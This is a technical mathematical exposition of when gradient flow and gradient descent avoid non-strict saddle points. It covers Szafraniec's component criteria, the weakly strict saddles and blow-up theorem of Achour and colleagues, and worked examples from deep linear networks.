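Szafraniec writes the flow as x' = +∇f, so the signs below are reversed for descent. The first criterion compares {p > 0} on the unit sphere with {f > 0} on a very small sphere around the saddle. If {f > 0} has fewer connected components, infinitely many trajectories converge to the saddle. The second compares {p ≤ 0} with {f ≤ 0} in the same way. If {f ≤ 0} has fewer components, the stable set contains a nonempty open set.

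We can follow the proof of the first criterion on f = x² + y³. The trajectories that converge with ℓ = k form as many connected pieces as {p > 0} has components. Here p = x² is positive on two arcs of the circle, so there are two pieces, and each is a single trajectory along one half of the x-axis. The set of all converging trajectories has as many connected pieces as {f > 0} has components, and {f > 0} has only one. The two trajectories therefore belong to a single connected family, so infinitely many others must also converge.

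| | x² + y³ | x³ − 3xy² | x³ + 3xy² | x³ + xy² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does p have a positive, non-degenerate local minimum? | no | no | yes | no |
| Components of {p > 0} and {f > 0} | 2 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Components of {p ≤ 0} and {f ≤ 0} | 2 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Stable set | half-plane | three rays | quarter-plane | one ray |

In the plane, an infinite family of converging trajectories always fills an open set, as Szafraniec (2019) notes in *On the family of trajectories of an analytic gradient flow*. The family has finitely many connected pieces, each either a single trajectory or a sector of them. The stable set therefore has measure zero exactly when only finitely many trajectories converge.

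In three dimensions, infinitely many trajectories can converge to a saddle and still occupy zero volume. One of Szafraniec's examples is, after a reflection, f = xyz + z⁴. The leading term p = xyz is positive in four octants, and z⁴ joins them in pairs across the z-axis, so {p > 0} has four components and {f > 0} has two. Infinitely many trajectories of f converge to the origin, but only four trajectories of p do.

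To see that their union is null, note that f decreases to zero along a converging trajectory. It is therefore positive until then, which means that z can never be zero. While z is positive,

(x − y)' = z(x − y),

so any difference between x and y grows, and the trajectory can converge only if x = y. While z is negative, x + y grows in the same way, and convergence requires x = −y. The stable set lies in two planes. In the plane x = y, it contains a two-dimensional region close to the origin, roughly where |x| < z.

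If we replace xyz with z(x² + y²), x and y shrink while z is positive, and an open cone around the positive z-axis converges to the origin. The second criterion detects this because {p ≤ 0} has two components, the closed lower half of the sphere and the north pole, while {f ≤ 0} has only one.

### What the criteria leave undecided

Each criterion is sufficient for many trajectories to converge, and we can conclude nothing when it fails. Smooth changes of coordinates preserve the component counts, so the counts are the same for x³ + 3xy² and x³ + xy², although the first saddle attracts a quarter of the plane and the second a single trajectory. The condition on local minima of p does separate these two functions, but it does not cover x² + y³, where the relevant minimum of p is zero and the cubic term determines the outcome.

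None of the criteria can prove that a saddle is avoided. In three or more dimensions, even a proof that the stable set has no interior would not be enough, because a closed set can have positive volume without containing a nonempty open set. The criteria also apply only to gradient flow and to one critical point at a time, so they do not cover gradient descent with a finite step size or a continuum of non-strict saddles.

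Achour and colleagues write that little is known in general about the stable set of even a single critical point. But they prove avoidance for a class of non-strict saddles defined by a condition on p, and this class includes the saddle of x³ − 3xy².

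## Weakly strict saddles and the blow-up theorem

The Hessian of x³ − 3xy² is zero at its saddle, but the cubic terms still make almost every trajectory turn away. Achour and colleagues generalized this into a test that uses only the leading term of the Taylor series, and gradient flow avoids any saddle that passes it.

### The definition

Let f be smooth, and place the saddle at the origin with f(0) = 0. Let k be the lowest order at which some partial derivative of f is nonzero there. As in the previous section, P is the sum of the Taylor terms of degree k, and p is the restriction of P to the unit sphere. A unit vector u is a critical point of p if moving u along the sphere does not change p to first order. The Hessian of p at such a point acts on vectors v perpendicular to u:

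vᵀ∇²p(u)v = vᵀ∇²P(u)v − k p(u)|v|².

The saddle is weakly strict if, at every critical point u of p, either p(u) < 0 or the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue. It is also tamed if all the critical points of p are isolated. Because the sphere is compact, p then has only finitely many critical points.

Trajectories move inwards where p is positive, so the definition allows directions that lead to the saddle, as long as some nearby directions turn away from them.

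### Strict saddles are weakly strict

If the Hessian H of f is not zero at the saddle, then k = 2 and P(x) = ½xᵀHx. The critical points of p are the unit eigenvectors of H. At an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, p equals λᵢ/2 and its Hessian has eigenvalues λⱼ − λᵢ, where λⱼ runs over the other eigenvalues of H.

Every strict saddle is weakly strict. At a strict saddle, the smallest eigenvalue λ₁ is negative. At an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, p is negative if λᵢ < 0, and the Hessian of p has the negative eigenvalue λ₁ − λᵢ if λᵢ ≥ 0.

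The converse holds when k = 2. The function p has its minimum at an eigenvector for λ₁, where the Hessian of p has no negative eigenvalue, so the definition requires λ₁ < 0. A non-strict saddle can therefore be weakly strict only if its Hessian is zero.

A strict saddle is tamed exactly when all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are different. The strict saddle of x² + y² − z² at the origin is not tamed, because every unit vector in the xy-plane is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue 2, so p has a circle of critical points.

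### Testing the definition on examples

The function x³ − 3xy² has p(θ) = cos 3θ, whose critical points are the multiples of 60°, where p alternates between 1 and −1. Where p is 1, its second derivative is −9, so the saddle is weakly strict and tamed. The function x³ + 3xy², whose saddle attracts a quarter of the plane, fails the test at θ = 0, where p has a local minimum with value 1 and second derivative 3.

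Achour and colleagues work through the example ½(xyz − 1)² − ½ = ½x²y²z² − xyz, where P = −xyz. On the sphere, p has 14 critical points. Six lie on the coordinate axes, where p is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The other eight are the points (±1, ±1, ±1)/√3. At four of these p is negative, and at the other four both Hessian eigenvalues are −2/√3. The origin is therefore weakly strict and tamed.

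| Function | Critical points of p with value zero or more | Weakly strict | Starts that converge to the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ − 3xy² | three maxima, value 1 | yes | three rays |
| ½x²y²z² − xyz | four maxima, value 1/(3√3); six saddles, value 0 | yes | four half-lines |
| x³ + 3xy² | a minimum, value 1; two maxima, value √2 | no | a quarter of the plane |
| x³ + (3/2)xy² | a degenerate maximum, value 1 | no | one ray |
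| xy² | a minimum and a maximum, value 0; two maxima, value 2/(3√3) | no | two half-lines |
| x² + y³ | two minima, value 0; two maxima, value 1 | no | a half-plane |
| y² − x⁴ | two minima, value 0; two maxima, value 1 | no | a line |

In three of the examples, the saddle fails the test but still has a null stable set. Each fails at a critical point of p that is degenerate or has the value zero. If p has no such critical points, a saddle fails only when p has a non-degenerate local minimum with a positive value, and the saddle then attracts an open set. So for almost every P, the saddle passes the test exactly when its stable set is null. For x³ + axy², this holds for every a except 0 and 3/2.

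The last two functions in the table both have a square as their leading term, so the test cannot distinguish them. Achour and colleagues suggest first separating off the directions of positive curvature with the splitting lemma of Gromoll and Meyer. By this lemma, f is, in suitable coordinates, a sum of squares plus a function h with zero Hessian, and we can apply the test to h. For y² − x⁴, h = −x⁴. The unit sphere in one dimension consists of the points 1 and −1, and p is −1 at both, so h passes. For x² + y³, h = y³ fails because p(1) = 1 and there is no direction along the sphere in which to move away from the point 1.

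The lemma's coordinates do not preserve the gradient flow, but we can do this reduction on a centre manifold instead. This is a surface that the flow maps into itself, tangent at the saddle to the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. On this surface, the flow is the gradient flow of the restricted function, which has the same leading term as h.

Harmonic polynomials, whose unmixed second derivatives sum to zero, often pass. If P is harmonic, the Hessian eigenvalues of p at a critical point u sum to −k(k + d − 2)p(u). If p(u) > 0, at least one eigenvalue is negative. If p(u) = 0, the eigenvalues sum to zero, so at least one is negative unless they are all zero. Both x³ − 3xy² and xyz are harmonic.

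The test also applies to functions with complicated higher-order terms. Szafraniec considers a function that becomes, with its sign reversed for descent,

−xyz − x⁴y + 2y⁴z − 3xz⁴.

Using a computer program, Szafraniec showed that infinitely many trajectories converge to the function's isolated critical point at the origin. The leading term is again −xyz, so the saddle is weakly strict and tamed. By the theorem below, these trajectories together occupy zero volume.

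### Blowing up the saddle

The proof replaces the saddle with a sphere of directions. It starts from the previous section's equations for r' and u', where x = ru, r = |x| and u is a unit vector. When k ≥ 3, both right-hand sides vanish at r = 0, so the equations do not show how the flow behaves there. We therefore divide both by their common factor, r^(k−2). This changes how fast a trajectory moves but not the path it follows, and it amounts to using a new time s with ds = r^(k−2) dt. The equations become

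dr/ds = −r (k p(u) + terms of order r),
du/ds = −∇p(u) + terms of order r.

These equations also make sense at r = 0, where r stays at zero while u follows the gradient flow of p on the sphere. This construction is called a blow-up because it expands a single point into a sphere.

For x³ − 3xy², the new equations are exactly

dr/ds = −3r cos 3θ and dθ/ds = 3 sin 3θ.

On the positive x-axis, r decays like e^(−3s) in the new time and like 1/(3t) in the old one. A trajectory starting there at r = 1 takes 333 units of the old time to reach r = 0.001, but only 2.3 units of the new time.

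Moussu used the same blown-up equations in 1997 to study the directions in which trajectories approach a critical point. A review of that work, *On the dynamics of gradients. Existence of invariant manifolds* (1998), cites a 1977 paper by Dumortier for the technique. Achour and colleagues add the use of a centre-stable theorem on the sphere to show that the stable set is null.

### Why every rest point has an unstable direction

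The rest points of the new flow on the sphere r = 0 are the points (0, u*) where u* is a critical point of p. To find the linear part of the flow there, Achour and colleagues first prove that the blown-up vector field has continuous first derivatives up to r = 0. The matrix of these derivatives has four blocks:

| | r | u |
|---|---|---|
| dr/ds | −k p(u*) | 0 |
| du/ds | a column from the terms of degree k + 1 | −∇²p(u*) |

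Because the upper-right block is zero, the matrix's eigenvalues are −k p(u*) and the negatives of the eigenvalues of the Hessian of p. The higher-order terms of f do not affect them. Small deviations grow if the matrix has a positive eigenvalue, which happens exactly when p(u*) < 0 or the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue. This is the condition in the definition of a weakly strict saddle.

For x³ − 3xy², the eigenvalues are −3 and 9 at θ = 0, and 3 and −9 at θ = 60°. A trajectory that starts at r = 1 and θ = 10⁻⁶ first moves inwards along the x-axis while its angle grows. Since r³ sin 3θ stays constant, r falls to about 0.014 and then increases as θ approaches 60°.

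For x³ + 3xy², both eigenvalues at θ = 0 are −3, so this rest point attracts all nearby points, including an open set with r > 0. More generally, all the eigenvalues are negative at any non-degenerate local minimum of p where p is positive, so the saddle attracts an open set whenever p has such a minimum.

For x³ + (3/2)xy², the eigenvalues at θ = 0 are −3 and 0, so the linear part does not determine whether the angle moves toward or away from zero. Including the next term gives dθ/ds ≈ (3/2)θ³ near θ = 0, so the angle moves slowly away from zero. When the linear part is inconclusive, Achour and colleagues suggest repeating the blow-up at the degenerate rest point to get a finer test.

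If the saddle is weakly strict, we can apply a centre-stable theorem at each rest point u* to get a neighbourhood B(u*) and a null set E(u*) that contains every trajectory staying in B(u*) forever. The theorem requires a full neighbourhood of the rest point, but the blown-up flow is meaningful only for r ≥ 0, so Achour and colleagues extend the vector field to slightly negative r. The choice of extension does not matter, because a trajectory with r > 0 cannot cross r = 0.

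### Why trajectories must approach a rest point

If a trajectory stays within distance R of the saddle forever, it also exists for all values of the new time s. Otherwise s would stop at a finite value, r would have a positive lower bound up to that moment, and the old time t would stop at a finite value too.

On this trajectory, du/ds differs from −∇p(u) by at most a constant times R. When R is small, u nearly follows the gradient flow of p, so p decreases except where its gradient is very small. We want to show that u eventually stays within any chosen distance δ of the critical points of p.

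1. At distance δ/2 or more from the critical points, the gradient of p has a positive minimum length. Each time u comes to a point at distance δ or more, it spends at least a fixed amount of time in this region, because its speed is bounded. If R is small enough, p falls by at least some fixed amount D during each such visit.
2. Choose finitely many numbers that cover the range of p, with gaps smaller than D, and make sure that none of them is a critical value of p. The gradient of p is nonzero wherever p equals one of these numbers. If R is small enough, p can cross each of them only downwards, and so only once.
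3. From some time onwards, p therefore stays between two neighbouring numbers. A later visit as in step 1 would lower p by more than the gap between them, which is impossible.

The proof of Achour and colleagues uses the same two facts about p, but in terms of the limit points of u.

We now use tameness to complete the local argument. There are finitely many rest points, so we can choose disjoint neighbourhoods B(u*) around them. For small enough δ and R, the trajectory eventually lies in the union of these neighbourhoods. It cannot jump between them, so it stays in a single B(u*) from some time onwards and enters the null set E(u*).

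To get back to the starting point, we take preimages under the time-one map of the blown-up flow, as in the covering proof. The union of all preimages of the finitely many sets E(u*) is null, and it stays null when we change coordinates from (r, u) back to x = ru.

The result is local. Every tamed weakly strict saddle has a neighbourhood B and a null set W such that any trajectory that stays in B forever starts in W. The third clause of the centre-stable manifold theorem gives the same property, but here W need not be a manifold.

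### The theorems for sets of saddles

Since the local theorem covers all trajectories that stay near the saddle, the countable cover of Panageas and Piliouras works here too. Achour and colleagues prove two results for gradient flow:

- If f is smooth and C is any set of tamed weakly strict saddles, the starting points whose trajectories converge to a point of C form a null set.
- If f is analytic and not constant, and C is a bounded connected component of its critical set consisting only of tamed weakly strict saddles, the starting points whose trajectories come arbitrarily close to C also form a null set.

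The second result is about the weak stable set of C, which can be larger than the strong stable set when the function is not analytic. Neither result assumes that the saddles are isolated.

The second result excludes more cases than it first seems to, because strict saddles can fail to be tamed. Consider

f(x, y, z) = z⁴ − (x² − x⁴ − y²)².

The figure eight x² − x⁴ − y² = 0 in the plane z = 0 is a bounded component of the critical set and crosses itself at the origin. Away from the crossing, the Hessian at each point has one negative eigenvalue and two zero eigenvalues. These saddles are strict but not tamed. At the crossing, the Hessian is zero and P = z⁴ − (x² − y²)², so the origin is a tamed weakly strict saddle.

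The theorem does not cover this curve, but we can combine it with the older result for strict saddles. Because f is analytic, every trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to the curve converges to one of its points. The starting points that lead to a strict saddle form a null set, as do those that lead to the origin, so almost no starting point leads to the curve. A direct calculation confirms this, since the absolute value of x² − x⁴ − y² never decreases along a trajectory and only starting points where it is zero can reach the curve.

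### Non-strict saddles in this class are isolated from one another

The crossing of the figure eight is a non-strict saddle, and all the other saddles near it are strict. The same is true of the origin for xyz, where three lines of strict saddles meet. This follows from the definition, and it limits how far the theorems apply to continua of saddles.

Suppose a weakly strict saddle with k ≥ 3 lies at the origin and other critical points qₙ = rₙuₙ converge to it. After passing to a subsequence, the directions uₙ converge to some u. Dividing ∇f(qₙ) = 0 by rₙ^(k−1) and taking the limit gives ∇P(u) = 0. Since k P(u) = u·∇P(u), the point u is a critical point of p with value zero. By weak strictness, some vector v satisfies vᵀ∇²P(u)v < 0. The Hessian of f at qₙ is rₙ^(k−2)∇²P(uₙ) plus smaller terms, so it has a negative eigenvalue for large n.

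All other critical points near a weakly strict saddle are therefore strict. So a function has at most countably many weakly strict saddles that are not strict, and these never form a curve. We could handle them with a simple countable union instead of the cover, as in the 2016 proof by Lee and colleagues.

Non-strict saddles that form a curve are never weakly strict, even when it is easy to prove that gradient descent avoids them. For x³ − 3xy² as a function on ℝ³, every point of the z-axis is a non-strict saddle. Gradient descent never changes the third coordinate, so the stable set of the whole axis consists of three half-planes and has zero volume. But none of these saddles is weakly strict, because p and its Hessian are both zero at u = (0, 0, 1).

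This matters for losses with a continuous symmetry, because the Morse index is constant on each orbit. If a non-strict saddle lies on an orbit with more than one point, every saddle on that orbit is non-strict and none can be weakly strict. Unless we first remove the symmetry, the blow-up theorem applies only to non-strict saddles that the symmetry leaves in place.

### Whether tameness is necessary

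Achour and colleagues use tameness in their proof to ensure that a trajectory ends up near a single rest point. If the critical points of p form a curve, finitely many of the neighbourhoods B(u*) still cover them, but without tameness u might drift along the curve and pass from one neighbourhood to the next forever.

A harmonic cubic on ℝ³ provides an example of a weakly strict saddle that is not tamed:

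f = z³ − (3/2)z(x² + y²).

This function is symmetric about the z-axis, so on the sphere p depends only on the height z, and p = (5z³ − 3z)/2. Its critical points are the two poles and the circles at heights 1/√5 and −1/√5. p is positive at the north pole and on the lower circle, and both are local maxima. The saddle attracts the positive z-axis and a cone through the lower circle, which together have zero volume, so gradient flow avoids this saddle even though it is not tamed.

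As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of the theorems without tameness, but known results on limiting directions cover most cases. If a trajectory converges to a weakly strict saddle, the limit points of u form a connected set of critical points of p, on which p has a constant value c.

- If c < 0, r would eventually grow, so this case cannot occur.
- If c > 0, r decays exponentially in the new time s, and u follows the gradient flow of p up to an exponentially small error. The Łojasiewicz inequality for the polynomial p then shows that u travels only a finite distance and converges. Moussu gives this argument and credits the result to Thom and Kuiper.
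- If c = 0, r may decay more slowly and the argument fails. But if f is analytic, u still converges by the theorem in *Proof of the gradient conjecture of R. Thom*.

Once u converges to a direction u*, the trajectory eventually stays in any of the finitely many neighbourhoods that contains (0, u*), and so ends up in a null set. The stable set of each weakly strict saddle of an analytic function is therefore null, whether or not the saddle is tamed. The stable set of any set of weakly strict saddles is also null, because at most countably many of these saddles are non-strict and the older theorem covers the strict ones. The result extends to bounded components because every trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to one converges to one of its points.

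This argument seems to make tameness unnecessary for analytic functions. For functions that are only smooth, it leaves open the case where p has a continuum of critical points with value zero. An example is a smooth, non-analytic function on ℝ⁴ with leading term w(x² + y² − z²), for which these critical points include two circles. We may not need u to converge in this example. Each circle is compact, and the blown-up flow expands some direction at the same rate at all of its points, so one centre-stable manifold for the whole circle could contain the drifting trajectories. The difficult case is a continuum that is not smooth or on which the expansion rates come arbitrarily close to zero.

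### Gradient descent with finite steps

All these theorems are for gradient flow. No general version for gradient descent appears to exist as of December 2026, and the change of time is the main obstacle. Near the saddle, one step of gradient descent changes the direction u by about

−αr^(k−2)∇p(u).

So u approximately follows gradient descent on p with an effective step size of αr^(k−2), which shrinks to zero as the trajectory approaches the saddle. We can remove the factor r^(k−2) for gradient flow by rescaling time, but we can't do this for gradient descent with a fixed α.

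Along a direction with p(u*) = c > 0, each step adds about k(k − 2)cα to 1/r^(k−2), so after n steps the effective step size is about 1/(k(k − 2)cn). For x³ − 3xy² this is 1/(3n), and step n multiplies a small deviation in the angle by about 1 + 3/n. The deviation therefore grows like n³, rather than exponentially as it would at a strict saddle.

These effective step sizes have an infinite sum, which is the condition Muşat and Boumal need for strict saddles and vanishing steps. But their theorem also requires the same sequence of maps for every starting point, and here the effective step size depends on r, and therefore on the trajectory. A discrete blow-up theorem would have to allow for this dependence.

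We can sometimes avoid the problem by looking at volumes, as the previous section did for x³ − 3xy². Suppose P is harmonic with k ≥ 3 and p has no critical points with value zero. Then |∇f| is at least a constant times r^(k−1) near the saddle. This implies a Łojasiewicz inequality, so every converging trajectory has finite length and the sum of r^(k−1) over its steps is finite.

One gradient-descent step multiplies small volumes by det(I − α∇²f). Because P is harmonic, this factor differs from 1 by at most a constant times r^(k−1), so the product over all steps stays above a positive number. A set of positive volume therefore cannot shrink to the saddle. If the gradient-descent map also has the Luzin N⁻¹ property, gradient descent avoids the saddle from almost every starting point in the whole space. The result covers the cubic z³ − (3/2)z(x² + y²), but not xyz, because p then has six critical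 points with value zero.

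## Deep linear networks: a test case with many non-strict saddles

The volume argument at the end of the previous section does not cover the function xyz. Up to sign, xyz is the leading term in the loss of a neural network made of a chain of three weights with no activation functions. Networks without activation functions are called deep linear networks. They compute linear functions of their input, but their loss is not convex, and with three or more layers it has many non-strict saddles. Researchers know exactly where these saddles are, but have proved only in special cases that gradient flow avoids all of them.

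### The network and its loss

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn. The matrix Wⱼ has size dⱼ × dⱼ₋₁, where d₀ is the dimension of the input, d_N is the dimension of the output and the other dⱼ are the widths of the hidden layers. If the columns of X are the training inputs and the columns of Y are the desired outputs, the squared loss is

L(W₁, …, W_N) = ½‖Y − W_N⋯W₁X‖²,

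where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

The loss depends only on the product W = W_N⋯W₁, whose rank is at most r, the smallest of the dimensions d₀, …, d_N. Training therefore amounts to finding the best fit among matrices of rank at most r. The product does not change if we replace Wⱼ with GWⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ with Wⱼ₊₁G⁻¹ for any invertible G. Because of this symmetry, every critical point except the origin lies on a continuous orbit of critical points.

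Kawaguchi proved in 2016, under mild conditions on the data, that every local minimum of L is global and that every other critical point is a saddle. With two weight matrices, all the saddles are strict. With three or more, the origin is a non-strict saddle, because the lowest-order non-constant term of the loss there has degree N. In the version of Kawaguchi's theorem given in *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019), a saddle is strict if the product of the inner matrices, W_{N−1}⋯W₂, has rank r.

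### Which saddles are strict

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022) gave a complete test in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*. They assume that XXᵀ is invertible, that the output dimension is at most the input dimension, that XYᵀ has full rank, and that certain singular values computed from the data are distinct.

To keep the formulas short, suppose that the data are whitened, which means that XXᵀ = I. Apart from a constant, the loss is then ½‖Z − W‖² with Z = YXᵀ. Let

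Z = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ > σ₂ > … > 0,

be the singular value decomposition of Z, in which the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the vᵢ. At every critical point, W is a sum of k of these terms for some k ≤ r.

- If W is not the sum of the first k terms, the point is a strict saddle.
- If W is the sum of the first r terms, the point is a global minimum.
- If W is the sum of the first k terms and k < r, the point is a saddle, and the individual matrices determine whether it is strict.

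In the last case W is the best fit of rank k. The test then considers each pair of layers i > j and the ranks of two products,

Wᵢ₋₁⋯Wⱼ₊₁ and Wⱼ₋₁⋯W₁ZᵀW_N⋯Wᵢ₊₁,

where an empty product counts as an identity matrix. The saddle is non-strict exactly when, for every pair, at least one of the two products has rank k.

We can see where these products come from when k = 0, so that W = 0. Changing Wᵢ by tA and Wⱼ by tB adds a term of order t² to W, and this term lowers the loss by t² times the trace of

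A (Wᵢ₋₁⋯Wⱼ₊₁) B (Wⱼ₋₁⋯W₁ZᵀW_N⋯Wᵢ₊₁).

If one of the two products in brackets is zero for every pair, the loss has no negative curvature in any direction.

As an example, take three 2 × 2 weight matrices and let Z be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.

| Product W at the critical point | Loss ½‖Z − W‖² | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | saddle, strict or non-strict |
| diagonal with entries 0 and 1 | 2 | strict saddle |
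| diagonal with entries 2 and 0 | 0.5 | saddle, strict or non-strict |
| Z | 0 | global minimum |

Both types in the third row occur. If W₃ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0, W₂ is the identity and W₁ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, then adding t to the lower-right entries of W₁ and W₃ changes the loss to ½(1 − t²)². The loss falls by about t² for small t, so the saddle is strict. If instead all three matrices are diagonal with entries ∛2 and 0, each has rank 1 and the saddle is non-strict. Changing their lower-right entries from zero to x, y and z changes the loss to ½(xyz − 1)², which has no second-order decrease at the origin.

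In general, the non-strict saddles occur at exactly r values of the loss, one for each k < r. In 2022, Achour and colleagues tested the Adam optimiser, a variant of gradient descent with adaptive steps, on a five-layer network. Adam quickly moved away from a strict saddle but stayed near a non-strict one for many epochs.

### A chain of three weights

With one neuron per layer and Z = 1, the loss is

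f(x, y, z) = ½(xyz − 1)².

The gradient of f is (xyz − 1)(yz, xz, xy). It is zero on the surface xyz = 1, where f has its global minima, and on the three coordinate axes, where at least two coordinates are zero. On the axes, the Hessian of f equals that of −xyz, so the saddles there are strict except at the origin, where the Hessian is zero.

We can find the stable set of all these saddles exactly. Writing q = xyz, gradient flow is

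x' = yz(1 − q), y' = xz(1 − q), z' = xy(1 − q).

The derivatives of x², y² and z² all equal 2q(1 − q), so x² − y² and y² − z² never change. The product q obeys

q' = (1 − q)(x²y² + y²z² + x²z²),

so it moves towards 1 and never crosses it.

Suppose first that one coordinate, say z, starts strictly smaller in absolute value than the other two. The expression in the second bracket is then always at least the positive constant (x² − z²)(y² − z²), so 1 − q decays exponentially and the trajectory converges to a global minimum. From (−1.1, −1, −0.9), for example, this constant is about 0.076 and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−0.15t). The product q is negative at first, but z soon crosses zero and q becomes positive.

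A trajectory that does not start at a saddle can therefore reach one only if its two smallest coordinates are equal in absolute value. It must also start with q < 0, because q cannot return to zero from above. These conditions are also sufficient. For example, if y = z and x ≤ −|y|, then y and z stay equal and x stays negative, so q never becomes positive and the trajectory must end on the x-axis.

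If all three absolute values are equal, the trajectory converges to the origin. This happens on four rays, one in each octant where xyz < 0. On the ray x = y = z = −s, the flow is s' = −s²(1 + s³), so s decays like 1/t. If only the two smallest absolute values are equal, the trajectory converges to a nonzero point on an axis. These starting points form six flat sectors, two for each axis, each between two of the four rays. The rays point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron and the sectors pass through its edges, like a soap film on a tetrahedral wire frame. Together, the rays and sectors have zero volume, so gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

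Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, use the same conserved differences and state that the loss decreases whenever x² − y² and y² − z² are both nonzero. The condition x² ≠ z² is also needed, because the saddles on the y-axis other than the origin satisfy the first two conditions.

The origin is the tamed weakly strict saddle from the previous section. The 14 critical points of −xyz on the unit sphere match the geometry of the flow. The four maxima are the directions of the rays that lead to the origin, the four minima are directions in which trajectories leave it, and the six saddles are the directions of the axes, where the other critical points lie.

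For this function, conservation gives a shorter proof that also works for chains of any length. At a saddle of ½(w₁⋯w_N − 1)², at least two weights are zero. A trajectory can converge to the saddle only if those two weights start with equal squares, and the starting points with wᵢ² = wⱼ² for some i ≠ j lie in finitely many hyperplanes. The proof is the same for strict and non-strict saddles.

### Gradient descent on the same chain

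Gradient descent does not conserve the differences of squares. One step multiplies x² − z² by

1 − α²(1 − xyz)²y²,

and the other two differences change in the same way, with x² or z² in place of y². This is enough to show that gradient descent avoids the origin too.

Suppose a sequence converges to the origin. Near the origin, all three factors lie between 0 and 1, so the order of |x|, |y| and |z| stays fixed. Let |x| ≥ |y| ≥ |z|. By the Łojasiewicz argument, the steps have finite total length. Each step is at least about α|xy| long and y² ≤ |xy|, so the sum of y² over all steps is finite. The product of the factors for x² − z² therefore stays above some positive number. So x² − z² can tend to zero only if it is already zero, in which case |x| = |y| = |z|.

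The sequence must therefore land on one of the four lines where |x| = |y| = |z|. For almost every step size, preimages of null sets under gradient descent are null, so the starting points that reach these lines form a null set. The other saddles are strict, and gradient descent avoids them for almost every step size by the theorem of Musat and Boumal.

### Almost every flow reaches a best fit of some rank

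For general weight matrices, Bah and colleagues first prove that every gradient-flow trajectory converges, assuming only that XXᵀ is invertible. The loss never increases, which keeps the product W bounded, but individual matrices could in principle still grow while others shrink. The conserved quantities prevent this. For the three-weight chain, if x² − y² = c and x² − z² = c', then

(xyz)² = x²(x² − c)(x² − c'),

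so x cannot be large while the product is bounded. For matrices, the differences

Cⱼ = Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

are constant under the flow. Using them to rewrite WWᵀ gives (W_NW_Nᵀ)ᴺ plus terms of lower degree, which bounds W_N and then all the other matrices. Because the loss is a polynomial, the Łojasiewicz inequality shows that the trajectory has a limit.

Bah and colleagues then show that a critical point is a strict saddle whenever W is not a best fit among matrices of its own rank. Gradient flow avoids these saddles from almost every starting point, so it converges to a point where W is a best fit of some rank k. The theorem does not determine k. It allows any value from 0, where the network outputs zero, up to r, or up to the rank of YXᵀ if that is lower.

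For two layers, they prove that k is the full rank, so almost every flow reaches a global minimum. If k is smaller, the best fit leaves out some term σuwᵀ of Z. Since the rank of W is less than the number of hidden neurons, some unit vector v in the hidden layer either satisfies W₂v = 0 or is perpendicular to every output of W₁. Adding tκuvᵀ to W₂ and (t/κ)vwᵀ to W₁ adds t²uwᵀ to the product, which lowers the loss by σt². It also changes W to first order, but only through one of the two matrices, and we can make this change as small as we like by choosing κ. The saddle is therefore strict.

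With three layers, the missing term must also pass through W₂. If W₂ sends the relevant hidden directions to zero, we have to change all three matrices at once to lower the loss, and it falls only at order t³. This happens at the non-strict saddles, so the avoidance theorem for strict saddles cannot exclude them as limits.

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, extend both results to gradient descent under certain conditions on the step sizes. Under gradient descent the matrices Cⱼ drift, as the differences do in the three-weight chain, but they prove by induction that the drift stays bounded. The largest step size they allow does not shrink exponentially with the number of layers. They also conjecture that gradient flow reaches the full rank from almost every start for three or more layers too. Wendin and Altafini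 state in their 2025 survey that networks with narrow hidden layers still reach a global optimum from generic starting points, but give no proof.

### What the conserved matrices already exclude

The conserved matrices Cⱼ are enough to show that gradient flow almost always avoids some of the non-strict saddles. Every Cⱼ is zero at the origin, so a trajectory that converges there must also start with every Cⱼ equal to zero. This requires W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ at the start, which holds only on a set of measure zero. So gradient flow does not converge to the origin, the most degenerate saddle, from almost any starting point, whatever the number of layers.

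More generally, Cⱼ is a dⱼ × dⱼ matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the ranks of Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁. If this sum is less than dⱼ at a saddle, Cⱼ is singular there, so it was also singular at the start. When dⱼ is at most dⱼ₋₁ + dⱼ₊₁, the starting points with singular Cⱼ again form a null set. When dⱼ is larger, Cⱼ is singular for every starting point, so the argument gives no information.

For three layers of d × d matrices with Z invertible, the 2022 paper's classification implies that all three matrices have rank k at any non-strict saddle where their product has rank k. Almost no flow can therefore converge to such a saddle if k < d/2. For d = 1, this rules out k = 0, which is the only case. For d = 2, it rules out k = 0 but not k = 1, and for d = 3, it rules out k = 0 and k = 1 but not k = 2.

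Flows from some starting points cannot reach non-strict saddles of the remaining ranks either. At a non-strict saddle of rank k, C₁ has at most k positive and k negative eigenvalues. If C₁ is positive definite at the start, as it is for an open set of starting points, k cannot be less than d. Almost every flow from this set therefore reaches a global minimum. The conjecture is harder when C₁ and C₂ have eigenvalues of both signs, because the conservation laws then don't rule out non-strict saddles of rank d/2 or more.

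### Why the blow-up theorem does not close the gap

In their blow-up paper, Achour and colleagues apply the definition of a weakly strict saddle to deep linear networks. They state that a saddle is weakly strict if the number of zero weight matrices equals the degree of the loss's leading term at that saddle, and that, in particular, the origin is weakly strict whenever XYᵀ ≠ 0. They conjecture that their avoidance theorem holds without tameness, and expect this to have many applications to linear networks.

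Tameness requires the critical points of p, the leading term on the unit sphere, to be isolated. If a hidden layer has at least two neurons, this usually fails, because rotating the layer leaves p unchanged and so its critical points come in continuous families. The three-weight chain meets the requirement because a single neuron has no continuous rotations.

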